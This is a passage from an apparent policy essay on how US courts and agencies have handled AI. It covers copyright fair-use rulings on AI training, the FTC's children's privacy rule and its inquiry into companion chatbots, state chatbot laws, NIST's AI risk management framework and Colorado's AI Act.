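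The Office's opinion on fair use could therefore count only as far as it persuaded a judge. When Part 3 came out in unfinished form on 9 May 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco were considering whether to decide fair use without a trial. The authors in both cases filed the report within days, according to *With summary judgment pending, Kadrey, Bartz plaintiffs cite Pre-Publication version*, a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website where the law professor Edward Lee tracks these lawsuits. The authors suing Meta cited a 2017 appeals court decision that gave the Office "at least" Skidmore weight. In the other case, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called the document an "interim report". It asked the judge, if he considered the report at all, to read the whole discussion of fair use and not just the pages the authors had picked.

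Part 3 was a mixed case under the Skidmore test. It was thorough and drew on a long public inquiry. But it was a draft, the administration was trying to remove the official responsible for it, and its theory of market dilution was too new to have a history of consistency.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup considered Anthropic's uses of books separately. He ruled that training Claude on them was fair use, and "spectacularly" transformative, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic had never trained on some of those copies, and Bruni points out in *Training on Trial* that the company might, oddly, have been better off if it had trained on all of them. On market harm, Alsup noted that the authors had not alleged that Claude's output was substantially similar to their books. He compared their fear of a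 flood of new works to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce too many competitors.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta won again, but Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because a language model can produce countless competing works with a fraction of the time and labour that people need. He thought AI-generated books would probably have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales, but could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. The authors lost because they had not backed this argument with evidence. Experts could not get Meta's model to reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because of poor lawyering on the other side.

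Neither judge waited for a final report or treated the draft as binding. Chhabria's reasoning about pirated books and competing works was close to the Office's, while Alsup's was not. Both judges disagreed with the Office about licence fees.

| Question | Copyright Office, Part 3 | Alsup, *Bartz* | Chhabria, *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a flood of competing works that copy nothing count as market harm? | Yes | No | Yes, with evidence |
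| What if the company used pirated books? | Counts against fair use but does not settle it | Keeping them in a library infringes, whatever happens later | Matters mainly if it helped the pirate sites or their users |
| Do lost fees for AI training licences count as harm? | Yes, where a market exists or is likely | No | No |

The dispute over competing works will probably decide the larger cases. Lee argues that dilution would punish works that infringe nothing and in effect give authors rights over a style or genre, which copyright has never protected. Bruni shares some of this concern, but observes that the statute requires judges to consider the effect of the "use", and that training, unlike learning a style by reading, begins with word-for-word copies.

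The judges' view of licence fees also weakens the Office's advice that Congress should let a licensing market develop. Alsup and Chhabria both reasoned that authors could not count lost training fees as harm, because any unlicensed use would then be harmful by definition. Their concern about circularity is fair, but their view gives copyright owners less bargaining power in that market.

### Piracy, settlement and an appeal

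The largest payment so far came from the part of *Bartz* that Anthropic lost. Copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which normally range from $750 per work to $150,000 for wilful infringement. The case covered roughly 480,000 books, so Anthropic faced between $360 million and $72 billion in damages. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The settlement paid authors for past piracy and left open whether AI companies need permission to train. It also ended the chance that an appeals court would review Alsup's reasoning. According to Contreras, *Kadrey* had no early appeal of the fair use ruling, and by July 2026 the judge had scheduled a trial on other issues.

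The first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training did so in a case about a search engine, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a startup, offered lawyers an AI tool for finding passages in court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages marked from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes.

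The appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair because it had a very similar purpose and Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The court also noted that Ross's AI was not generative and only returned passages from existing court opinions.

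Both sides can still argue over what *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* means for generative AI. Madigan (2026) makes the copyright owners' case in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use, and the group has since filed a brief supporting OpenAI. The ruling is more useful to the owners of reference works than to novelists, because a company that trains a chatbot on a legal database to sell legal research looks much like Ross, while one that trains on novels to build a general assistant does not.

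The OpenAI litigation should test the broader question. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by the middle of that month.

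### The Justice Department and the Copyright Office

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the case before Stein, giving the federal government's official position in a lawsuit between other parties. The department argued that training is highly transformative and that judges should consider it separately from any infringing output. It rejected the Copyright Office's theory of market dilution and warned about national security and competition. It told the court that requiring paid licences would put American AI companies at a "competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

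The filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report by Fischer and Flynn (2026). By 17 November, seven House Democrats and no Republicans had signed a letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche, whom the administration had tried to install as acting Librarian of Congress the year before. They were "alarmed" that his department had not consulted either office. They asked why it had intervened after the administration had said the courts should decide, and which outside companies had supplied material, according to Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*.

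The complaint that the Justice Department didn't consult the Copyright Office is stronger than the complaint that it intervened. A government that wants courts to decide a question can still tell them how it would like them to decide, and the department did not need Stein's permission to file. But the Copyright Act directs the Office to help federal departments on copyright questions, and the Office had spent more than two years on this one. The department could have asked for the Office's views and still disagreed with them.

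Stein can ignore the statement, as Sag, a law professor who agrees with most of it, notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). If Stein applies the Skidmore test, the Office has the advantage of a more thorough document and public comments, while the department has the advantage that its 20-page statement is final. Fischer and Flynn report a publisher's criticism that the department calls licensing cumbersome without taking a position on whether it is feasible. The two parts of the government contradict each other on dilution, so a judge has little reason to defer to either.

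Ross drew the appeals court's attention to the statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross four weeks after the department's filing.

### Congress waits for courts that defer to Congress

Three weeks after the two rulings, Lee (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, also advised senators to "wait and see" how trial judges, appeals courts and perhaps the Supreme Court resolved the cases. He thought both judges had gone further than they needed to, Alsup on piracy and Chhabria on dilution, and that the national interest in AI called for caution from everyone. Bruni, by contrast, thinks judges are poorly equipped to predict effects on employment or on competition with China and should leave these questions to Congress.

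The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1984, in *Sony v. Universal City Studios*. Film studios had sued in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. By five votes to four, the justices held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use and that Sony could keep selling the machines. They explained that the Court had consistently deferred to Congress when major innovations changed the market for copyrighted works. They added that Congress might take a fresh look at the technology, but courts could not apply laws that Congress had not yet written.

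Congress can cite Lee and the Copyright Office for leaving AI training to the courts, and a court can cite *Sony* for leaving the hardest part to Congress, so each can wait for the other. The delay helps whoever benefits from the existing practice. In 1984 that was Sony, and Congress never imposed a royalty on video recorders. Today it is mostly the AI companies, though Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows that they run a risk while they wait.

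The circle is less complete than it appears, because a judge with a case to decide cannot decline to rule on fair use. The justices ruled on it even in *Sony*. Judges can leave to Congress everything that fair use does not cover, such as a disclosure duty, a compulsory licence or a fund for authors, none of which a court can create.

### Were the courts faster?

For a first answer, they sometimes were, measured against the Copyright Office's 30 months.

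| Case | Filed | Trial judge's decision on fair use | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | May 2020 | February 2025 | 57 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | June 2025 | 24 |
| *Authors Guild v. OpenAI* | September 2023 | None by mid-November 2026 | 38 so far |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | June 2025 | 10 |

Alsup ruled unusually quickly, in ten months, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the two rulings of June 2025, issued within a week of each other, conflicted. A national answer takes much longer. The appeals court in *Ross* ruled more than 19 months after the trial judge. If Stein rules early in 2027 and an appeal takes as long, the appeals court in New York will decide in the autumn of 2028, and the Supreme Court, if it takes the case, probably in 2029. A decision in 2029 would come about six years after the first authors sued OpenAI,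 roughly twice as long as callers and consumers waited between the FCC's request for comments and *Duguid*.

The early rulings did not reduce the number of lawsuits either. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 46 at the end of June 2025, and its map *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) showed 138 on 29 August 2026. The total overstates the number of active disputes with AI developers because it includes settled and dismissed cases and some against pirate libraries. Some of the growth may come from the Anthropic settlement, which showed lawyers how much a piracy claim could be worth.

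Case-by-case judgment also puts a heavier burden on the first defendants. An agency that writes a rule usually gives companies time to comply, while a court applies its decision to what the defendant has already done. Ross closed in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it. Ross said the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise money. The trial judge decided four years later that its copying was not fair use.

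Most of the early suits concerned books and articles that companies copied to train their models, but chatbots now also fetch web pages and reproduce parts of them in their answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked Stein for permission to file a brief on this difference, Rijo reports. It thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use and that reproducing fetched pages probably is not. If Stein rules only on training, publishers may have to start again on the reproduction of fetched pages, which now worries many of them more.

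## The Federal Trade Commission: children's privacy online and AI chatbots

Congress left fair use to judges, but in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) it told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write binding rules on young children's data online. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law and has up to five commissioners. The act let it use ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking.

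Under the FTC's rule, a company must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. The rule applies to websites and online services aimed at children, and to any other service whose operator actually knows that a user is under 13.

The FTC has written or updated its children's online privacy rule three times, taking longer each time. Congress set a deadline only for the first version, giving the FTC a year, and the agency published it in November 1999, about a year after the act. An update that began in April 2010 took 33 months. The latest began in July 2019 and took 69 months, after which companies had another year to comply.

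### Six years and nine months

The FTC (2025) described the history of the latest update when it published the final text. In July 2019 it asked for comments on educational software, voice-enabled devices, and general platforms that host children's material made by others, and it received more than 175,000. Many came from people who made YouTube videos. Google, which owns YouTube, agreed that September to pay $170 million over its collection of children's data. On 11 January 2024 the FTC published a proposed rule, which drew only 279 distinct comments.

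The commissioners approved a final version on 16 January 2025. President Trump took office four days later and told agencies to hold back rules that the Federal Register had not yet published, so the text did not appear until 22 April. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

| Interval | From | To | Months | Who held the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem to request | July 2019 | July 2019 | 0, because the 1998 act already applied | Nobody |
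| Request to expert product (the proposed rule) | July 2019 | January 2024 | 54 | FTC |
| Product to binding rule | January 2024 | April 2025 | 15 | FTC for 12 months, then the freeze for 3 |
| Rule to compliance | April 2025 | April 2026 | 12 | Companies |

Zero is a generous figure, because the FTC knew about part of the problem well before it opened the review. Smart speakers had been in homes since 2014, and the FTC had issued a policy on recordings of children's voices in 2017.

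The freeze attracted attention but delayed publication by only three months, and the compliance deadline by the same three, since the year for compliance ran from publication. The stage before anyone outside the agency could read a draft took 78 percent of the time to a binding rule, compared with roughly 60 percent in GAO's sample of federal rules. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the process unusually lengthy and pointed to the two rounds of comments, several drafts and negotiation among the commissioners. The comments alone can't explain four and a half years, given that the much smaller Copyright Office got through more than 10,000 in several months.

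When the FTC last updated the rule, in 2013, Snapchat was still gaining users and TikTok did not exist, according to IAPP. In the 54 months before the 2024 proposal, the pandemic moved schoolwork onto commercial software (2020), Character.AI opened a service for chatting with invented characters (2022), OpenAI released ChatGPT (2022), and Snapchat put a chatbot in its users' chat lists (2023). By the time companies had to comply, toymakers were selling internet-connected toys with chatbots inside. A March 2026 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) urged the FTC to act against any unfair or deceptive claims about such toys, which sellers often describe as educational without evidence. On the METR trend, the length of tasks that AI models could complete would have doubled more than eleven times between the opening of the review and the compliance date.

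### What the rule covers and what the FTC dropped

The new rule deals with AI mainly through consent. A company that wants to give children's personal information to another company to train AI must get separate consent from parents, because the FTC decided that such training is never integral to the service the child is using. For example, if a reading app for eight-year-olds wants to give recordings of its users to a speech-recognition developer, parents can agree to the app but refuse to share the recordings, and the app cannot turn the child away for that. A company that trains its own model on its young users' data needs only a parent's general consent.

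The FTC also added biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates, to the definition of personal information. It kept an exception that lets a service record a child's spoken request without a parent's consent if it uses the audio only to respond and deletes it immediately afterwards. A chatbot toy could use this exception, but not if its maker keeps the recordings to improve the product.

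Some of what the FTC left out matters more for AI than what it put in.

The FTC had proposed rules for educational software, the first subject in the 2019 request. After more than five years of work, it dropped them to wait for the Department of Education, which had said in the autumn of 2024 that it intended to propose changes to its own rules on student records. The FTC did not want its rules to conflict with those changes. IAPP suggested another possible reason, that the commissioners wanted a text all five could support, though it found no sign of this in their statements.

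The FTC also dropped a proposed limit on using children's contact details to prompt them to spend more time online, for example through push notifications. Most commenters on that point opposed the limit, and the agency accepted that it might conflict with the 1998 act and with free speech. The agency also narrowed the biometric definition by removing "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data", because some of that data cannot identify anyone.

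One nonprofit asked the FTC to cover AI chatbots and deepfakes as techniques for keeping children engaged. The agency replied that the few comments it had received on engagement techniques were varied and general, and that it would not amend the rule to address such techniques "at this time". This was reasonable for a rule about personal data. But the comment period had closed in March 2024, before most of the public argument about companion chatbots, and the next chance to raise the subject will come when the FTC updates the rule again.

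The FTC cannot extend the 1998 act to teenagers, because the act covers only children under 13 and only Congress can raise that age. For teenagers, the first interval, from problem to request, has not ended.

### The slower procedure for everything else

COPPA rules are easier for the FTC to write because Congress let the agency use notice and comment. Section 5 of the FTC's founding act also gives it a general power to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy. When it writes rules under that power, it must follow a different procedure, which Congress created in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975.

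The FTC first publishes an advance notice and sends it to the committees in Congress that oversee it. Before it can propose a rule, it needs reason to believe that the practice it wants to regulate is prevalent, based on its past orders against companies or other evidence of a widespread pattern. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the agency must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives with the proposal. It then holds a hearing, where interested people can speak and may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts that matter to the outcome. The agency publishes a final analysis with the final rule, and anyone who challenges the rule in court can argue that substantial evidence does not support it.

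The law professor Jeffrey Lubbers calculated in 2015 that FTC rules under this procedure had taken about five and a half years on average, compared with just under three years for rules the agency wrote by notice and comment.

Congress made some of this procedure difficult on purpose, partly in response to a 1978 FTC proposal to limit advertising of sugary food during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board said the plan would make the agency a "great national nanny", according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Congress then cut back the agency's powers with a 1980 law that stopped the advertising proceeding and added the advance notice and the economic analyses to the procedure.

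The FTC's "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make ending a subscription as easy as starting one, later failed because of the analysis requirement. The FTC published an advance notice in October 2019, proposed the rule in 2023, held hearings in early 2024 and issued the final rule that October. It had estimated that the rule would cost less than $100 million a year, so it published no preliminary analysis. The judge who ran the hearings then found that the cost would be higher, but the FTC still published only the final analysis, with the rule.

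On 8 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, six days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. The judges held that by skipping the first analysis, the FTC had denied businesses the chance to comment on its reasoning about costs and alternatives. They did not decide whether the rule was good policy. The effort had lasted 69 months, the same time the children's update took to become binding.

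The $100 million threshold is easy to cross. The FTC had estimated that about 106,000 businesses sold subscriptions of this kind, so an average cost of $943 each would reach it. Congress set the threshold in 1980 and has not adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to nearly $400 million by 2025. The FTC could have avoided losing in court by doing the analysis anyway, so its own mistake was partly to blame. But skipping the analysis was tempting because the full procedure is so long, and the agency was already in the fourth year of the rulemaking.

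The rulemaking that came closest to covering AI got less far. In August 2022 the FTC published an advance notice on "commercial surveillance", its term for how companies collect, analyse and sell information about people. The notice asked 95 questions, including several on automated decisions and on harm to children and teenagers, and received more than 11,000 comments. More than four years later, the FTC has not proposed a rule.

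### Chatbots while the FTC studies them

Many children had started using chatbots by the time the rule took effect. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* reported on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The share who had used an AI chatbot or companion was 36 percent at age 9, 55 percent at 11 and 73 percent at 13. Almost half of those aged 9 to 12 had used one, though the most popular services officially require users to be at least 13.

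The new children's rule covers a chatbot offered to the general public only if its maker actually knows that a particular user is under 13. A company that asks for a birth date and gets a false one usually doesn't know.

Other surveys asked what young people use chatbots for. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17. Those who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health, according to *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026). Both groups of researchers said they could not tell whether chatbots made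 people feel worse or whether people who already felt bad turned to chatbots.

The FTC's study could help with this question, because companies hold records that surveys cannot reach. On 11 September 2025 the agency ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The questions covered, among other things, how the companies enforce their own age limits and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to respond. Only three commissioners voted, all Republicans, because President Trump had fired the two Democrats in March. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the president's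 power to remove such officials.

By early December 2026, almost fifteen months later, the FTC had not published a report. In June, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that he expected to release one "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years, and that he had kept the list of companies short so the report would come out before the industry had changed completely. He also said data was "already arriving". This was nine months after an order with a 45-day limit, which suggests that collecting the answers took far longer than the order allowed.

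A report in 2027 would be fast by the agency's standards, but it would not be binding. If the FTC then began writing a chatbot rule under its general power and took the average time that Lubbers found, it would finish in 2032 or 2033.

Companies may change in the meantime, and their data may change owners. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on Markus Brinsa's personal blog, describes a bankruptcy filing and a $10 million offer for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. Under the reported terms, the chat histories would be transferred without asking users again. If that account is right, COPPA's consent requirements could help only users under 13, and most people on this kind of app are older.

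### What the states did

States acted without waiting for the study. New York had already passed a law on AI companions when the FTC opened its inquiry, and California's legislature passed SB 243 on the day the agency announced it (DLA Piper, *AI companion bots*, 2025). Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, eleven months after its introduction.

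SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a published procedure for handling conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

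The law passed quickly partly because it required little. On the day Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill could ban minors from using such tools altogether. The three-hour reminder may also miss most children. In the Common Sense survey, young people who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it. The reminder would reach the heaviest users, who may be most at risk, but a legislature with the FTC's data might have chosen a different interval.

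By June 2026, according to MLex, at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, including Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Colorado, and more than 35 had introduced or enacted targeted restrictions. The Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, though its members expected the bill to be hard to pass. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counted nearly 100 state bills. It warned of conflicting laws that would be costly to follow and do little for children, and said that many of the bills copied failed ideas for regulating social media, such as age verification and blanket bans.

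This harm from federal delay affects companies as well as children. Ferguson hopes his study will be useful to state legislators, but many of them will have voted before they can read it.

### Suing instead of writing rules

The FTC's defenders can reply that it does not need a chatbot rule, because Section 5 already bans unfair and deceptive practices and the agency can sue any company that engages in them, however new the product. Ferguson takes this view. He told MLex that he would apply existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising to chatbots instead of creating new AI doctrines. Dickinson similarly argues for leaving new technology to general law.

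Rytr sold an AI writing tool that, from 2021, could produce customer reviews on request, including details the user had never supplied. The FTC announced a complaint and a proposed settlement in September 2024, more than three years after the feature appeared, and made the order final that December. Rytr paid nothing, but the order barred it from selling a service for writing reviews or testimonials. In December 2025, about a year later, the FTC cancelled the order, saying that the complaint had unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson had voted against the case when he was in the minority. By contrast, an administration that wants to repeal a rule normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court.

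The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, though it can seek fines from the start when a company has broken a rule. The Supreme Court weakened section 5 suits further in April 2021, when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could no longer use its quickest route through the courts to get customers their money back.

In May 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a government case over Alexa, its voice assistant. The government had accused it of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, using them to improve its software and failing to honour parents' requests for deletion. Advocacy groups had complained to the FTC about Amazon's smart speaker for children in May 2019, four years before the settlement. The case still ended eight months before the FTC proposed its new children's privacy rule. Enforcement can be faster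 than rulemaking, but the payment in this case depended on a rule that already existed.

Ferguson also wants to study chatbots before he sues over them. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. Others have already sued, including Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and families who have filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies. The FTC has since become more active on AI in general. By the end of September, it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is at most the start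 of a case, and the Alexa and Rytr cases give some idea of how long the rest can take.

The FTC can act within months by issuing a policy statement. Companies that want to keep young children off a service need to check ages, which may mean collecting a face scan or an identity document from a child. The rule forbids this without a parent's consent. An industry commenter had asked for an exception for photographs, but the final rule of April 2025 did not include one. In February 2026 the FTC announced in a policy statement that it would not take action against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect such information without consent, if they use it only to determine age, delete it promptly and meet some other conditions. The statement came ten months after the final rule, which had taken 69 months.

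The agency had used similar shortcuts before. In 2013 it approved quiz questions as a way to verify a parent's identity, and in 2015 it approved matching a parent's face to an identity document. It did not write either method into the rule until 2025, but companies could use both in the meantime, so the delay did little harm.

However, the FTC can use a policy statement only to say it will overlook something the rule forbids, not to forbid something the rule allows. A later commission could withdraw the statement without a rulemaking, and state attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA, can still bring cases. The FTC could act within a year for companies that want to check ages, but it has no tool nearly as fast for parents who want limits on what a chatbot may say to a fourteen-year-old.

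## NIST's risk management framework and the laws that rely on it

Companies don't have to follow NIST's technical documents, but NIST can publish one fairly quickly, while the FTC usually takes years to bind companies. Congress founded NIST in 1901 to keep the country's measurements consistent, and it now belongs to the Department of Commerce. Some of its computer security standards bind federal agencies, but nearly everything else it publishes is voluntary, and it can't fine anyone.

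NIST's lack of enforcement power helps it get information, since a company has more reason to describe a product's failures to a laboratory than to a regulator that might punish it. Companies also like being free to ignore the resulting guidance. The software company Workday, in an endorsement that appears in House Science Committee Democrats' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, welcomed the bill's plan for a voluntary NIST framework. Legislators still favour the arrangement. The U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill, would write NIST's AI testing centre into law without giving NIST new enforcement authority.

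### The deadline and the drafts

The 2020 bill became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act. Under the U.S. Code, NIST's director "shall work to develop" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI within two years, and update it periodically. Read literally, NIST only had to be working on the framework by the deadline, and the law set no penalty for missing it.

NIST asked the public for information in July 2021, about seven months into the two years. It published a concept paper that December, a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a copy of its web page. It also held three workshops, and more than 240 organisations contributed. *AI Risk Management Framework Is Among Emerging Federal Initiatives on AI* (2021), in the newsletter Privacy In Focus, said the framework might greatly influence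 how companies handled AI risks, even though it would be voluntary.

NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after its two-year deadline. The work took just under 25 months, about half the four-year average in GAO's sample of federal rules. The comparison favors NIST because a voluntary document needs no White House review and companies have little reason to challenge it in court.

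OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight weeks earlier, after both public drafts were out. The final text mentions large language models in passing, as a possible subject for a supplement.

### What a company has to do

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under GOVERN, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility for AI risks. Under MAP, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Under MEASURE, it tests the system and tracks the risks. Under MANAGE, it decides which risks to deal with first and what to do when something goes wrong. Each function has numbered subcategories, each describing a result to achieve.

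Under MEASURE 2.11, a company should evaluate the fairness and bias problems it found in the MAP stage and document the results. Suppose an employer's software selects 300 of 1,000 male applicants for interview and 210 of 1,000 female applicants, so that women get interviews at 70 percent of the men's rate. To satisfy the measure, the employer has to calculate and record something like that figure. The employer chooses the test, the groups to compare and the size of gap that is too large. The 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests were more specific, and treated a rate below 80 percent of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

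The employer sets its own limit under another subcategory, MAP 1.5, which asks organisations to determine and document their "organizational risk tolerances". An employer that documented a tolerance of 65 percent and kept using the software would be following the framework, and so would one that chose 90 percent and withdrew it. NIST says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", that its actions are not a checklist, and that some organisations may choose to use only some of the subcategories.

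This flexibility suits a document meant for both hospitals and video game studios, but it causes problems when a legislature uses the document as a legal test. NIST advised organisations to take their risk limits from existing law and regulation, and to set a reasonable limit themselves where there is none. If a state law refers companies to the framework for the meaning of reasonable care, the framework may therefore refer them back to the law.

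### Generative AI, agents and an unfinished revision

NIST released a generative AI supplement to its risk management framework on 26 July 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT's release. It lists 12 risks, including confident false statements and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. NIST wrote it under President Biden's executive order on AI and left it on its website after President Trump revoked the order.

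AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, raise different problems, and NIST's work on them is at an earlier stage. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft report, open for comment until 18 December, that defines terms for attacks on agents and defences against them. The draft is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop about responding when AI systems malfunction, get misused or come under attack. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to look at new resources for AI developers. It is also preparing a supplement for critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined in an April concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*.

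According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", while leaving legal definitions unchanged. By the next day, NIST had retitled its main web page on the subject *Super intelligence* but still listed the framework there under its old name.

Revising the framework has taken much longer. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST's web page for *AI RMF 1.0* still described a revised version as "in progress". The revision is likely to affect GOVERN 3, an entire category about workforce diversity. These changes should not take long to draft, so NIST may be updating more than those passages, or it may be in no hurry to edit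 a text that hundreds of organisations helped write. If the METR trend held, the length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled about six times between the framework's publication and August 2026.

### Colorado's AI Act

A legislature that wants AI rules can write its own standard, wait for an agency to write one, or borrow an existing one. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Fryc describes the third option as increasingly common among the states. Ohio did something similar for data security in 2018, giving businesses a defence to some data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

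Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, about five weeks after the bill's introduction. The act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. From 1 February 2026, companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Companies using them would also have needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the latest version of NIST's framework or of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

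The framework also formed part of a defence. Suppose a mortgage lender found that its software was unlawfully discriminating against Black applicants, and fixed it. If the attorney general sued anyway, the lender could have won by proving that it had found and cured the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or its own review, and that it otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework or an equivalent. A lender that learned of the problem only from the attorney general would not have had this defence, even if it had followed the framework.

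The defence never came into use. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it in their 2025 session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They could not agree on changes, and in a special session that summer they agreed only to move the start date to 30 June 2026. Polis set up a working group in October 2025. The group released its proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The House voted 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

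The new law requires companies to disclose when automated technology materially influences an important decision about someone, explain a bad outcome, and offer a human review. It leaves discrimination to existing civil rights law, much as Dickinson recommends for new technology in general. It has no duty of care, required risk programme or defence based on NIST's framework. In place of the old defence, companies get 60 days to correct a violation, according to Byte Back (2026).

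### Why Colorado changed its mind

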